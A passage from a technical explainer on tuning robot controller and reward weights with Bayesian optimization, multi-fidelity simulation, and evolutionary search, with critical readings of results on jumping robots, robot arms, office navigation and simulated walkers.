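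The acquisition function multiplies expected improvement by the probability of success. In the earlier example with candidates A and B, the expected improvements were 0.022 and 0.027, so the search tested B. If A has a 95% chance of success and B has 60%, the products are 0.021 and 0.016, and the search tests A.

Marco and colleagues compared this method with three penalties on artificial functions with two, six and ten parameters. The penalties were an upper bound on the cost, the first score, and the worst score so far. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the method came closer to the optimum within 100 evaluations than all three penalties on every function. It also failed less often. With ten parameters, 78% of its evaluations succeeded, against 50% to 53% with the penalties.

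They then used the method to teach Solo, a light four-legged robot, to jump. High jumps draw a lot of current, and if the current gets too high, the motors shut down and the robot crashes. The search tuned four gains over 50 jumps. The second model used the measured current of successful jumps to estimate the unknown limit at about 112 amperes. The best controller raised the robot's body to 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after careful tuning by hand. That is a 34% higher jump, measured from the resting height of 0.25 metres.

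The best jump used about 104 amperes and lay close to the settings that failed. A search with a cautious limit on current might have missed it, so tolerating crashes probably helped here. However, the method does not protect against failures during the search, and it works best when successful runs include a measurement of whatever causes them. For crashes that leave no usable score, when no such measurement is available, Stenger and colleagues describe a simpler option that replaces the missing score with a pessimistic prediction from the surrogate. This keeps the surrogate smoother than a fixed penalty would and needs no second model.

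## Combining a simulator with the real robot

Scoring each candidate required Apollo's arm to balance the pole for two minutes. Most robots also have a simulator, which can run the same test in seconds without wearing out hardware. But every simulator gets some of the physics wrong, and a search that relies on it tends to find weights whose controllers score well because of those errors.

### Why the best simulated score is too good

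Suppose a simulator leaves out the delay between a command and the motor's response. With a small penalty on rapid corrections, a controller can react strongly to every deviation and track almost perfectly in simulation. On the real robot, the corrections arrive late and the robot shakes. This is metric gaming even if tracking error is the right thing to measure, because the controller achieves low error only in simulation.

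Random errors are enough to cause the problem. In an invented example, ten weight settings all have a true tracking error of 0.30 metres per second. The simulator's estimate for each setting is off by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The search keeps the setting with the lowest simulated error, which is about 0.22 on average with ten settings and about 0.17 with 100. On the robot, the chosen controller has an error of 0.30 in both cases, so the longer search improves only the reported score.

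*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this the simulation optimization bias. For a score $J$ that the search maximizes, the definition is

$$b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta)\big] \ge 0$$

where $\theta$ is a setting and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is its average score in $n$ simulated worlds with randomly drawn physical parameters. The second term is the best average score that any single setting can reach over all such worlds. The bias is never negative, because choosing the winner after seeing the scores also selects for luck. An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm to the choice, since it leaves the ranking unchanged.

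### A model of the simulator's error

A few trials on the robot can correct the ranking if the surrogate model knows that the two kinds of score are related but different. Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, put both into one Gaussian process. They treat the real cost as the simulated cost plus an error, $J(\theta) = J_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + J_{\text{err}}(\theta)$, and add a switch $\delta$ to the inputs, which is 0 for a simulation and 1 for a robot trial. The kernel is

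$$k\big((\theta,\delta),(\theta',\delta')\big) = k_{\text{sim}}(\theta,\theta') + \delta\,\delta'\,k_{\text{err}}(\theta,\theta')$$

The product $\delta\delta'$ is 1 only if both results come from the robot. Two robot trials therefore share both parts of the covariance, while a simulation and a robot trial share only the first. A simulation reduces the uncertainty about the cost function on the real robot, but it cannot remove the part due to the simulator's error. Stenger and colleagues class such methods as multi-fidelity optimization, which combines sources that differ in accuracy and in the resources they require. A shortened training run could serve as the low-fidelity source in the same way.

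An invented example with three settings shows how this can reverse a ranking. A and B both put a small weight on smoothness and are half a length-scale apart. C has a much larger weight and is three length-scales from A. The simulator has tested all three without noise. The model gives the simulator's error a prior mean of zero, a standard deviation of 0.06, and a squared exponential kernel. The search now runs A on the robot and measures 0.32 instead of the simulated 0.20.

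| Setting | Simulated tracking error | Prediction for the robot after the trial of A | The same prediction with a length-scale six times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.316 ± 0.028 | 0.330 ± 0.005 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.241 ± 0.060 | 0.346 ± 0.028 |

The trial of A also makes the prediction for B worse, because the model assigns similar simulator errors to similar controllers. C now has the best predicted performance, although it came last in simulation. If C then measures 0.25 on the robot, two robot trials will have reversed the ranking without testing B.

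In the last column, the error's length-scale is too long, so the model treats the bad result as an offset that applies everywhere. C's prediction rises by almost as much as A's, and A still ranks first. C's true value of 0.25 is then more than three standard deviations below its prediction, so the search may never try it. If the length-scale is too short, the model applies the bad result too narrowly. At a fifth of the original length, the prediction for B rises only to 0.215, and the search would have to test A's neighbours on the robot one after another.

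The method is also poor at finding controllers that work well on the robot but badly in simulation. If a fourth setting D has a simulated error of 0.45 and a real one of 0.22, the model predicts a real error of about 0.45 ± 0.06, so the search is unlikely to test D on the robot. Because the search tests promising settings, it finds simulator errors that make a controller look too good but can miss those that make one look too bad.

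### Choosing between a simulation and a robot trial

Marco and colleagues' search chooses both the next setting and where to test it. It extends Entropy Search, the acquisition function from the Apollo experiment, and picks

$$\arg\max_{\theta,\; i \in \{\text{sim},\,\text{real}\}} \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta H_i(\theta)]}{t_i}$$

where $\Delta H_i$ is the information that the test would add about the best setting on the robot, and $t_i$ is its effort. Without the division, the search would always choose the robot. Suppose a simulation takes 1 second and would add 0.05 units of information, while a robot trial takes 30 seconds and would add 0.9. Per second, the simulation adds 0.05 and the trial 0.03, so the search simulates. Once another simulation would add only 0.01, the search turns to the robot. It can return to the simulator later.

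Marco and colleagues used these efforts of 1 and 30 seconds on a commercial cart that balances a pole, for which the manufacturer supplies a simulator. As with Apollo, the search varied design weights, one on the cart's position and one on the motor voltage, both on a logarithmic scale. Ten searches used both the simulator and the robot, and ten used only the robot.

| Search | Robot trials (average) | Simulations (average) | Total effort | Searches that ended without a stable controller |
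|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 3.5 | 0 | 105 s | 4 of 10 |
| Robot and simulator | 2.7 | 11.9 | 93 s | 0 of 10 |

In one search, the simulations first showed where controllers were unstable, and only the 10th and 14th tests ran on the robot. The final controllers from searches that used both the simulator and the robot were 33% better on average.

That percentage depends partly on how failures were scored and when the searches stopped. Each of the four failed searches entered the average with a cost of 0.06, the fixed penalty for instability. The searches were also very short. They stopped once the predicted cost at the best setting had barely changed for three iterations, and the model treated any untested controller as unstable. A robot-only search that began with a few unstable controllers could therefore have stopped before it found a stable one. The experiment is good evidence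 that simulations help a search avoid unstable controllers, but weaker evidence about how much robot time they would save in a longer search.

The researchers also built a good deal of knowledge about the simulator into the model before the search began. Simulated costs were systematically too low, so they assumed an average error of 0.02. They chose the length-scales and the expected sizes of the error from initial experiments and kept them fixed. Estimating these settings from two or three robot trials during the search could easily lead to the mistakes in the example with A, B and C.

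A simpler design uses the two sources in sequence. *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2025) first searches in simulation for regions with low objective values, then adds an error component to the surrogate and runs only real experiments. The user doesn't have to set an effort for each source, but the search cannot return to the simulator if the real results point to a region that was barely simulated.

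The trade-off would change with learned policies. An LQR controller takes almost no time to compute, so testing it in simulation is 30 times faster than testing it on the robot. A learned policy must be trained for each new set of reward weights before it can be tested either way. If training takes two hours, skipping a 30-second robot trial saves little time, and the reasons to skip it are to avoid wear, supervision and the risk of damage.

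### Simulation-aided tuning of 24 parameters

The cart had only two weights, whereas *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (He, von Rohr et al., 2024) uses a similar two-source model to tune 24 parameters on a Franka arm that balances a pole. An LQR controller with fixed cost weights keeps the pole upright. The 24 parameters, which are not cost weights, shape an extra, repeating hand motion meant to make the tip of the pole trace a figure eight. The outer metric adds up the distance between the tip and the desired path over 20 seconds, so a pole that stands still scores badly.

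Searching the whole range of so many parameters would take too many trials, so this search improves one current setting in small steps. The surrogate estimates which direction improves the score on the robot. Before each step, the search runs simulations until another one would barely improve that estimate, then switches to the robot. It takes the step once the surrogate gives at least a 95% chance of improvement. If simulations alone reach that threshold, the robot does not have to run for that step.

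He and colleagues ran each version five times. They set the initial motion at 0% and perfect tracking at 100%.

| Level reached | Robot runs without the simulator | Robot runs with the simulator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 26 | 71% |
| 80% | 132 | 58 | 56% |
| 90% | 175 | 117 | 33% |

At the 80% level, the simulator cut the time in motion from 44 minutes to 19. The saving shrinks as the controller improves. After eight steps, the search used the simulator much less, which He and colleagues attribute to shallower slopes near a good setting, where neighbouring settings perform similarly and simulated data no longer shows which direction is better.

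They also ran the search with 200 evaluations in the simulator alone and moved the result to the robot, where it did not perform well enough for the task. The search likely found a motion that was good for the simulated arm, but the real arm responded differently. The number of evaluations was probably sufficient, since the search on the robot needed 175 runs on average to reach 90%.

The same paper tests the method on three simulated tasks, where it usually made the fastest early progress. In those tasks, the "real" score was the simulated score plus an artificial error drawn from a Gaussian process, which is exactly the kind of error the surrogate assumes. The arm experiment is a better test because nobody chose the error, although the researchers still set the surrogate's length-scales and variances by hand.

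### Tuning wholly in simulation

Many searches use the robot only at the end. In *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Fadini, Ingole and colleagues (2025) tuned a UR10e industrial arm on a digital twin, a simulation matched to that particular machine. The arm had to trace a hexagon with 10-centimetre sides with its tip. The search varied 12 numbers: four cost weights in the predictive controller and eight gains in the feedback that corrects its commands.

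After 100 initial samples, the search ran for 200 iterations. The researchers compared ordinary Bayesian optimization with SAASBO, a version for many parameters whose surrogate starts with a prior that most of them have little effect. They reported a total tuning time of 66 minutes, which matches 200 evaluations of 20 seconds each. The initial samples would add about half an hour.

| Measure | Start | Ordinary method | SAASBO |
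|---|---|---|---|
| Outer metric on the twin | 2.677 | 0.703 (−74%) | 0.23 (−91%) |
| Average tracking error on the twin | 2.29 mm | 1.61 mm (−30%) | 1.33 mm (−42%) |
| Average tracking error on the real arm | 3.1 mm | – | 2.3 mm (−26%) |

The ordinary method's fall from 2.677 to 0.703 is a 74% reduction. The paper describes it as a 29.7% improvement, but that figure is the reduction in tracking error.

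The outer metric is also flawed. It is 80% accumulated cost and 20% computing time, and the accumulated cost, as the formula defines it, uses the same four weights that the search varies. The search can therefore lower the score by shrinking the weights, which the separate performance weights on Apollo prevented. All four weights did shrink. The weight on position fell from 100,000 to 41,000, which Fadini and colleagues take as a sign that overly aggressive tracking causes problems. But the weight on torque fell by almost the same factor, so the controller's preference for accuracy over low torque hardly changed.

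The tracking improvement is real, because the errors are measured in millimetres and do not depend on the weights. Most of it probably came from the feedback gains. The gain on joint position rose from 1 to 28.7, while the damping fell from 1 to 0.18. A simulator without delays might wrongly favour such stiff, lightly damped feedback, and the twin leaves out communication delays, friction and backlash. On the real arm, though, the tuned controller oscillated less than the default one. The improvement was 0.96 mm on the twin and 0.8 mm on hardware, so most of it carried over.

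This hardware test covers one path, the same one used for tuning. It compares the SAASBO-tuned controller only with the default, so SAASBO's lead over the ordinary method has been shown only on the twin.

Tuning on the real arm might have worked even better. Spahn and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Autotuning Symbolic Optimization Fabrics for Trajectory Generation*, compared tuning in simulation with tuning on a real Panda arm. They tuned 18 parameters of a motion planner rather than cost weights, using 60 trials per search. On the real arm, the accumulated distance to the goal was 0.16 metres with the parameters from simulation and 0.14 metres with those tuned on the robot. They attribute the gap to differences in the low-level controller that carries out the planner's commands, and they consider simulation sufficient when the requirements are relaxed.

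*PRISM*, the planner for two UR5e arms, needed far more evaluations. Each search ran 1,000 simulated episodes and took between 3 and 9 hours on one graphics card. The outer metric charges for collisions, poor coordination and a final position error, with a large extra penalty for missing the goal. The weights it found did much better in simulation than weights set by hand:

| Task | Success with hand-set weights | Success with tuned weights |
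|---|---|---|
| Lifting a ball | 75% | 100% |
| Handing over a cube | 60% | 95% |
| Moving a tray | 45% | 90% |
| Lifting a box | 45% | 80% |

These rates seem to rest on 20 runs each, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain, but all four are in the same direction. The search returns the weights with the lowest single score among the 1,000 episodes. An easy starting arrangement can produce a low score, so the search may have passed over better weights that were tested on harder arrangements.

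A larger concern is that the planner uses the MuJoCo physics engine to predict the results of its movements, and the search scores those movements in MuJoCo too. The planner's predictions are therefore almost perfect during tuning. The search does not penalize weights that leave a narrow gap to an obstacle, or just enough pressure to hold a ball, as long as the prediction is correct.

On hardware, the two arms carried a tray, moved a ball and handed over a cube among obstacles. Cameras tracked the objects and updated the simulation, and the planner replanned 10 to 16 times a second, which can correct many prediction errors before they grow. The paper presents these runs as demonstrations and gives no success rate for the real arms or hardware comparison with the hand-set weights. The box appears only in simulation.

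### Adding disturbances to the simulation

If the robot is not available for tuning, researchers can still make the simulation harder. *Robust Humanoid Locomotion Using Trajectory Optimization and Sample-Efficient Learning* (Yeganegi, Khadiv and colleagues, 2019) does this for a simulated humanoid with 27 joint motions. A planner with a very simple model of the body chooses the footsteps and the path of the centre of mass. The three terms of its cost function penalize missing the commanded speed, putting pressure near the edge of the foot, where the robot could tip, and relying on friction, because the foot could slip.

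Each candidate then walked in a simulation of the whole body. The outer metric was the speed error plus a penalty if the robot's final height showed that it had fallen. The researchers fixed the weight on speed at 1 and let the search vary the other two between 0 and 1,000.

| Simulated conditions | Best weight against tipping | Best weight against slipping | Evaluations to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
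| No disturbance | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Pushes | 150 | 97 | 21 |
| Slippery floor | 0 | 120 | 75 |
| Pushes and slippery floor | 77 | 427 | 25 |

Without disturbances, the search removed both safety terms, one against tipping and one against slipping. This suited the metric, because the terms slow the robot and nothing in the simulation made them necessary. But in a separate test with both weights at zero, the robot fell after a sideways push of 60 newtons for 0.2 seconds. With a weight of 70 against tipping, it kept walking. It still fell when the floor became more slippery than the planner assumed. Raising the weight against slipping to 30 prevented this fall, but the robot then took shorter steps and walked more slowly than commanded.

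The search can therefore produce robust weights, but only against the problems included in the simulation. The weights for the slippery floor do not protect against tipping, so they might fail under a push. The pushes also had the same timing and forces for every candidate, so the resulting weights may not suit other pushes. Yeganegi and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and name safe exploration as an extension that would matter for real hardware.

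## Indoor navigation: reward weights chosen by success rate

In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End to End*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) searched over the reward weights of a wheeled robot that drives through office buildings. A deep-learned policy has to train for hours under each set of weights before anyone can score it, whereas in the searches described so far, a computer could turn the weights into a controller almost at once.

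The policy is a neural network that reads a laser scanner, which measures the distance to obstacles in 64 directions across 220 degrees, and sets the robot's forward and turning speeds five times a second. Chiang and colleagues trained it for two tasks. In goal reaching, the robot drives to a nearby point, perhaps around a corner. In path following, it drives along waypoints that another program has laid out. All training took place in simulation, on a 23-by-18-metre map drawn from a real floor plan, with artificial noise in the sensors and motors but no moving obstacles.

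### Six terms and a yes-or-no score

The training reward for goal reaching has six terms:

$$r = w_{\text{step}} - w_{\text{dist}}\,d + w_{\text{coll}}\,C - w_{\text{turn}}\,|\omega| + w_{\text{clear}}\,c + w_{\text{goal}}\,G$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the goal, $\omega$ is the turning speed and $c$ is the distance to the closest obstacle. $C$ is 1 in a collision, $G$ is 1 when the robot reaches the goal, and both are otherwise 0. The search found negative values for $w_{\text{step}}$ and $w_{\text{coll}}$, so these two terms are penalties.

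The outer metric is much simpler. An episode scores 1 if the robot gets within a set radius of the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and the success rate is the average score over many episodes. For path following, the metric is the share of waypoints the robot reaches.

A yes-or-no score gives an untrained robot little to learn from, but it can still rank trained policies. In their follow-up on simulated walkers, Faust and colleagues explain that this score worked for navigation because many of the practice tasks are easy, such as reaching a nearby goal in an uncluttered space. A mediocre policy therefore scores above zero, and the search can distinguish it from one that never succeeds.

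Success rate is a noisy metric. A policy with a true success rate of 90% will score 90% give or take 3 points over 100 episodes. The metric also counts a near miss the same as a crash in the first second. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), which recommends ways to test robots that search for objects, lists the high variance of yes-or-no success as a known problem.

The metric also ignores how long the robot takes within the time limit, how much energy it uses and how close it comes to walls. The robot doesn't have to stop at the goal either. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) reserves "success" for robots that stop within the goal radius and has a separate, looser measure that only requires entering it. Chiang and colleagues' formula matches the looser measure.

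### Weights first, network sizes second

Chiang and colleagues first searched over reward weights with the neural network sizes fixed, and kept the weights whose policy had the best success rate. They then fixed those weights and searched over the number of neurons in each layer.

The second phase scored candidates by total training reward, which is a fair comparison here because they all had the same reward weights. A network might still collect more reward while reaching fewer goals.

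The search used CMA-ES to propose new candidates, so it is related to Bayesian optimization but has no surrogate model. It tried 1,000 candidates, 100 in parallel, which allowed roughly ten rounds. The first round was random, and later rounds could use the earlier results.

The search used no robot time. Each candidate trained for 5 million steps, which took about 12 hours. Faust and Francis (2019), in *Long-Range Robotic Navigation via Automated Reinforcement Learning*, put the total at 5 billion steps, or 32 years of driving. Chiang and colleagues report 12 days for the whole search. Ten rounds of 12 hours would take only five days, so the 12 days may include the second phase.

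Later work tries to reduce the number of full training runs. *EvoNav* (2026) has a language model write reward functions and first tests them without any training. It checks whether each function ranks recorded drives by success first, then progress, then collision avoidance, and only the better functions go on to more faithful tests. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) adjusts the weights during training instead of restarting for every new set. On a task in confined spaces, its policy reached an 80% success rate about 35% faster than one with weights set by an expert. However, it doesn't produce one fixed set of weights that can be reused in the next training run.

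### Large gains in the search, smaller gains in new buildings

Chiang and colleagues compared the resulting policies with hand-tuned ones, first on the outer metric during training and then in three simulated buildings not used in training.

| Task | Where | Measure | Hand-tuned | From the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reaching | Training map | Outer metric | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Goal reaching | Three new buildings | Success rate | 86.5% | 89% |
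| Path following | Training map | Outer metric | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Path following | Three new buildings | Success rate | 88.3% | 98.7% |

For goal reaching, the policy found by the search led the hand-tuned policy by 36 points on the training map but by only 2.5 in the new buildings. The lead shrank because the hand-tuned policy did far better in the new buildings. The other policy scored almost the same in both places, so overfitting to the training map doesn't explain the change.

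This suggests that the two tests differ in difficulty. Training episodes lasted 100 seconds, while the researchers allowed more time in the new buildings, so a policy that takes long, winding routes might run out of time in the first test but arrive in the second. The goal radius may also differ. The paper gives it as 0.25 metres in its description of the setup but 1.0 metre in its list of parameters found by the search. If the search could enlarge the target, part of the 0.90 may reflect an easier task.

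The path-following scores clearly measure different things. A policy that completes 98.7% of its paths must reach nearly all of their waypoints, so a waypoint share of 0.56 can only come from harder conditions or a different way of counting. The 100-second limit is a plausible cause because the paths in the new buildings connected points at least 35 metres apart and the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second.

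The path-following metric also has a flaw. The search could vary the spacing of the waypoints and the radius within which one counts as reached, and the score depends on both. It could have raised the score by enlarging the radius, much as Fadini and colleagues' search could lower its cost by shrinking the weights. It doesn't seem to have done so to any great extent, because it settled on a radius of 0.37 metres, not much more than the robot's own radius of 0.3 metres. Chiang and colleagues found that the policies became good only once they included these two settings in the search.

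The researchers repeated each evaluation 100 times. If that means 100 runs per building, the 2.5-point lead in goal reaching has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the two policies may be equally good at reaching the goal. The 10.4-point lead in path following has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even that gain can't be credited to the reward weights alone, because the search also chose the network sizes and waypoint settings, and the buildings test doesn't separate their effects. The network sizes probably helped. After the first phase, the best path-following policy still tended to lose learned skills as training went on, but after the second phase this no longer happened.

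### Twirling

The policies from the search drove smoothly forwards, while the hand-tuned ones kept switching between forward and reverse, which produced a twirling motion and longer paths. This difference is obvious on a map of the routes but doesn't show in the success rates. The scanner has a 140-degree blind sector behind the robot, so the hand-tuned policies were reversing the robot into places it couldn't see.

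In goal reaching, the hand-tuned policy reached the goal 86.5% of the time, even though it twirled in a way that people sharing a corridor with the robot would dislike. Success rate alone doesn't capture this problem, and by that measure the policy is nearly as good as the smooth one.

So a search on success rate could easily have returned a twirling policy. It may have avoided one because twirling leads to collisions behind the robot and wastes time, both of which lower the success rate. With a 360-degree scanner and longer episodes, twirling might not lower it at all.

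*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) proposed a metric that would register part of the problem. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, gives each episode the score

$$\text{SPL} = S\,\frac{L}{\max(P, L)}$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $L$ is the length of the shortest path and $P$ is the length of the path that the robot took. A robot that drives 15 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.67 instead of 1.

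SPL accounts for path length but not time, so a robot that spins on the spot ten times before setting off can still score 1. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) makes the same point about pausing and pivoting, and adds that SPL favours tight turns around obstacles even when a wider curve would be faster. Using time instead of distance would penalize the spinning, but it might also encourage the robot to rush past people.

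The hand-tuned policy's weaknesses may matter more on long trips. In *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, Francis, Faust and colleagues (2019) used the goal-reaching policy to drive between points on a roadmap of a building, so one trip consists of many short drives. They report success on 86.5% of trips in simulation, against 49% in their earlier work with a hand-tuned policy, and credit the better policy for much of the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the policy's effect, because the earlier roadmaps included connections that the policy could drive 85% of the time, while the later ones required at least 90%.

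### The reward of one time step

Chiang and colleagues published the weights their search found for goal reaching. Suppose the robot is 5 metres from the goal, 1 metre from the closest obstacle, and not turning.

| Term | Weight | Value at this step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | −0.446 | 1 | −0.446 |
| Distance to goal (negative) | 0.333 | −5 | −1.665 |
| Collision | −0.120 | 0 | 0 |
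| Turning speed (negative) | 0.153 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance | 0.671 | 1 | 0.671 |
| Goal reached | 16.081 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **−1.44** |

The robot loses 1.44 at this step and would lose about 7 per second if it stayed there. Moving closer to the goal or away from walls reduces the loss. Turning has little effect, since even the fastest turn subtracts only 0.153 per step.

The collision weight is strangely low. The robot loses 0.120 for hitting a wall, less than a tenth of what it loses for spending a fifth of a second 5 metres from its goal.

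### Why would a crash cost so little?

The answer depends on whether a collision ends the episode, which Chiang and colleagues do not specify. Two other groups trained on the same map: Francis and colleagues, and Faust, Ramirez and colleagues (2017) in *PRM-RL*. In both papers, an episode ends as soon as the robot gets too close to an obstacle, so the same rule probably applied here.

If so, the loss of the 16.081 goal bonus may not explain why a crash needs no penalty of its own, because a crash also spares the robot all the negative rewards on the way to the goal, and these can add up to more than the bonus.

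A rough calculation shows when that happens. In this calculation, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, or 0.2 metres per step. It can drive straight to the goal with 1 metre of clearance all the way, or it can drive into a wall 1 metre away while its distance to the goal stays about the same. The table gives the total reward for each choice, ignoring turning. The last two columns use a second set of weights, published by Francis and colleagues, which includes a collision weight of −31.75.

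| Distance to goal | Reach the goal (Chiang) | Crash (Chiang) | Reach the goal (Francis) | Crash (Francis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.1 | −10.8 | 6.0 | −37.5 |
| 8 m | −29.5 | −16.8 | −9.2 | −40.6 |

With Chiang and colleagues' weights, reaching a goal 5 metres away yields more reward than crashing only if the way is clear. A delay of eight steps, or 1.6 seconds, is enough to make crashing yield more. At 8 metres, crashing yields more even when nothing is in the way. *RL-RRT* (Chiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) reports that goals in training were up to 10 metres away.

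A perfect learner should therefore have crashed on purpose whenever the goal was far away, but the actual policy reached 89% of goals that were 5 to 10 metres away. The learning algorithm may have failed to find the crashing strategy. Alternatively, collisions may not have ended the episode in this search, in which case a robot stuck against a wall would keep losing reward and a small collision penalty would be enough.

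The published numbers may also be wrong or come from another run. Francis and colleagues state that they used the policy from the earlier paper, and the layer sizes they list for its main network are identical. But their weights are different, and they make reaching the goal score much higher than crashing at both distances. Their search covered collision weights from −100 to 0, so it could have selected a tiny one, but it selected a larger penalty.

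For these reasons, the collision weight of −0.120 is poor evidence that a navigation reward needs only a small collision penalty. Anyone who copies the weights should first check how their own simulator ends an episode. Francis and colleagues changed that rule for a simulated car, allowing it up to ten collisions in training, and its collision weight was −1.80.

### Runs on a Fetch robot

Chiang and colleagues then put the finished policies on a Fetch, a commercial wheeled robot, without further tuning. In the goal-reaching test, the goal was 13.4 metres away. The path-following route was 80.6 metres long, and the robot finished all three runs without a collision, covering about 240 metres. It turned more than in simulation, probably because of the delay between sensing and moving. In another test, it got through a corridor only 0.3 metres wider than itself on all four attempts.

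The robot also drove through a room where a person was playing with a dog. It reliably stopped or steered around them, and the only failures the researchers saw involved obstacles its scanner cannot detect, such as human feet, which are below its field of view. Simulated success rates would not have revealed this problem unless the simulator included such obstacles.

The Fetch runs took place only after the search had fixed the weights, and no candidate was scored on the real robot. The researchers report no hardware runs of the hand-tuned policies, so the tests show that the search's result works on the robot but not whether the search improved real driving.

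Francis and colleagues later tested the goal-reaching policy more thoroughly, again with a roadmap to guide it. Across three sites, 85.8% of the real trips succeeded, on average about 7 percentage points below simulation, although the real tests were stricter, counting near-collisions as failures. At one site, with the same policy and reward weights, the robot completed only 3 of 8 trips using a sparse roadmap and 11 of 13 using a denser one.

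## Simulated walkers: the same search under two outer metrics

Even a mediocre navigation policy reaches some nearby goals, so a yes-or-no score could guide the search in the office-building experiment. Getting up from the floor is harder. Of the roughly 1,000 policies Faust and colleagues trained for a simulated humanoid lying on the ground, few raised the torso to 1.4 metres, about its standing height. Many stalled near 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned only to sit up or rise to one knee. A yes-or-no score would count all of these equally as failures.

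Their 2019 experiment therefore used outer metrics that give partial credit. They ran each search under two metrics, with the same reward terms and learning algorithm.

### The setup

The four simulated bodies come from a standard set of benchmark tasks. Ant has four legs and eight motors. Walker has two legs and six motors and moves only in a vertical plane. Humanoid has 17 motors and has to run, while Humanoid Standup also has 17 but has to get up from the ground.

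The standard training rewards have the four terms described for Humanoid (speed, staying alive, motor effort and impact), except that Standup rewards torso height instead of speed and Walker has no impact penalty. The search varied only the weights on these terms.

The first outer metric was the distance travelled, or the height reached in Standup. The second was the standard return, the total reward under the benchmark's original weights. Those weights stayed fixed during the search, like the performance weights on Apollo.

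A Gaussian process bandit picks the candidates, although the paper's title refers to evolving rewards. The bandit applies the upper confidence bound rule to a surrogate model, so the method is Bayesian optimization, unlike the search in the navigation study. The first 100 candidates were random and trained in parallel. After that, each finished candidate added its score to the data and freed a machine for the next one, up to a total of 1,000. Each score was an average over 50 simulated runs.

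Faust and colleagues trained only in simulation, using two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). SAC took 2 million steps per candidate, or 2 billion for a full search of 1,000 candidates. On the two humanoid tasks, PPO took about 158 million steps per candidate, or about 158 billion for a full search. With 100 machines, a search takes about ten times as long as one training run.

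They compared the results with two baselines. One used the default learning settings. The other used the same optimization software to tune learning settings such as the learning rate, but left the reward unchanged.

### How large the gains were

With SAC, the reward search beat tuned learning settings on all four bodies under both metrics. With PPO, it did so only on Walker and Humanoid, again under both metrics.

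The largest gain was on Humanoid with SAC, where the policy from the reward search travelled 489% farther than the one with tuned learning settings, or almost six times as far. Faust and colleagues also report a 64% gain on Humanoid without naming the algorithm, which is probably PPO. They describe the gains on simpler bodies as relatively small.

Part of the 489% may come from training the baseline on one quantity and scoring it on another. If the baseline was trained on the standard reward, it learned to balance speed, low effort and staying upright, but was scored only on distance. The reward search could move the training reward closer to distance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reward search also beat the baseline under the standard return, where the baseline would have been trained and scored on the same quantity.

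The weights suggest another reason. The table gives the weights for Humanoid, divided by the weight on speed in each case.

| Algorithm and outer metric | Effort | Impact | Staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, standard return | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| SAC, distance | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| PPO, standard return | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| PPO, distance | 2.53 | 4.35 | 0.24 |

All four searches gave staying alive the lowest weight. If these weights multiply the standard terms, which the paper doesn't make clear, the searches cut the bonus for staying alive to between 3% and 24% of its usual size relative to speed. A smaller bonus makes standing still less rewarding, so it probably pushed the agent to start moving earlier in training. This seems to have helped even when the outer metric included the full bonus.

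The other weights are harder to interpret. The relative weight on impact differs by a factor of 12 between the two distance searches. With only one search per row, the difference could be due to the algorithms or to chance.

The winning weights may also have benefited from luck, because the search picks the best of up to 1,000 trained policies and the paper doesn't report retraining with those weights on new seeds. The tuned baseline also came from a search, so luck mostly affects the comparison with the default settings.

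### Scoring each winner on the other metric

A cross-evaluation takes the policy that did best under one metric and scores it on the other. It requires more simulated runs but no more training.

On Humanoid, the policies selected for distance went the farthest with both algorithms. On the other bodies, the policies selected for distance and those selected for the standard return performed about equally well. On the standard return, the policies selected for it came first in 13 of 16 comparisons. The three exceptions seem to be Walker and Standup with SAC, and Ant with PPO.

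A perfect search for the highest standard return would always score at least as high on that metric as a search with a different goal. The exceptions therefore show how much chance and a limited number of candidates can affect a result, even after hundreds of trainings.

Faust and colleagues conclude that a simple metric produces policies of similar quality. The scores support this, but the two metrics overlap heavily. Speed increases both distance and the standard return. Neither metric measures how natural the movement looks, so their agreement doesn't show that a policy moves naturally.

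### A loop of standing and falling

The videos show differences that are not visible in the scores. In the main text, Faust and colleagues write that Humanoid got into a loop of jumping and falling when they optimized it for the standard return, while the policy selected for height rose stably to just above kneeling.

The task was Humanoid Standup, not the running Humanoid, and height was a metric only for Standup. The appendix describes a SAC policy for this task that repeatedly fell and stood up, and it was the only policy that fully stood. None of the winning policies under the height metric stood fully, and the best ones held a steady crouch.

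The *Humanoid Standup* documentation from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the benchmark, gives the goal as standing up and then staying up. The looping policy stood up but did not stay up, and the crouching policy was stable but never stood.

The documented reward shows why the loop could score well. At each step, it is

$$r = \frac{z}{0.05} + 1 - 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{17} a_i^2 - \text{impact penalty}$$

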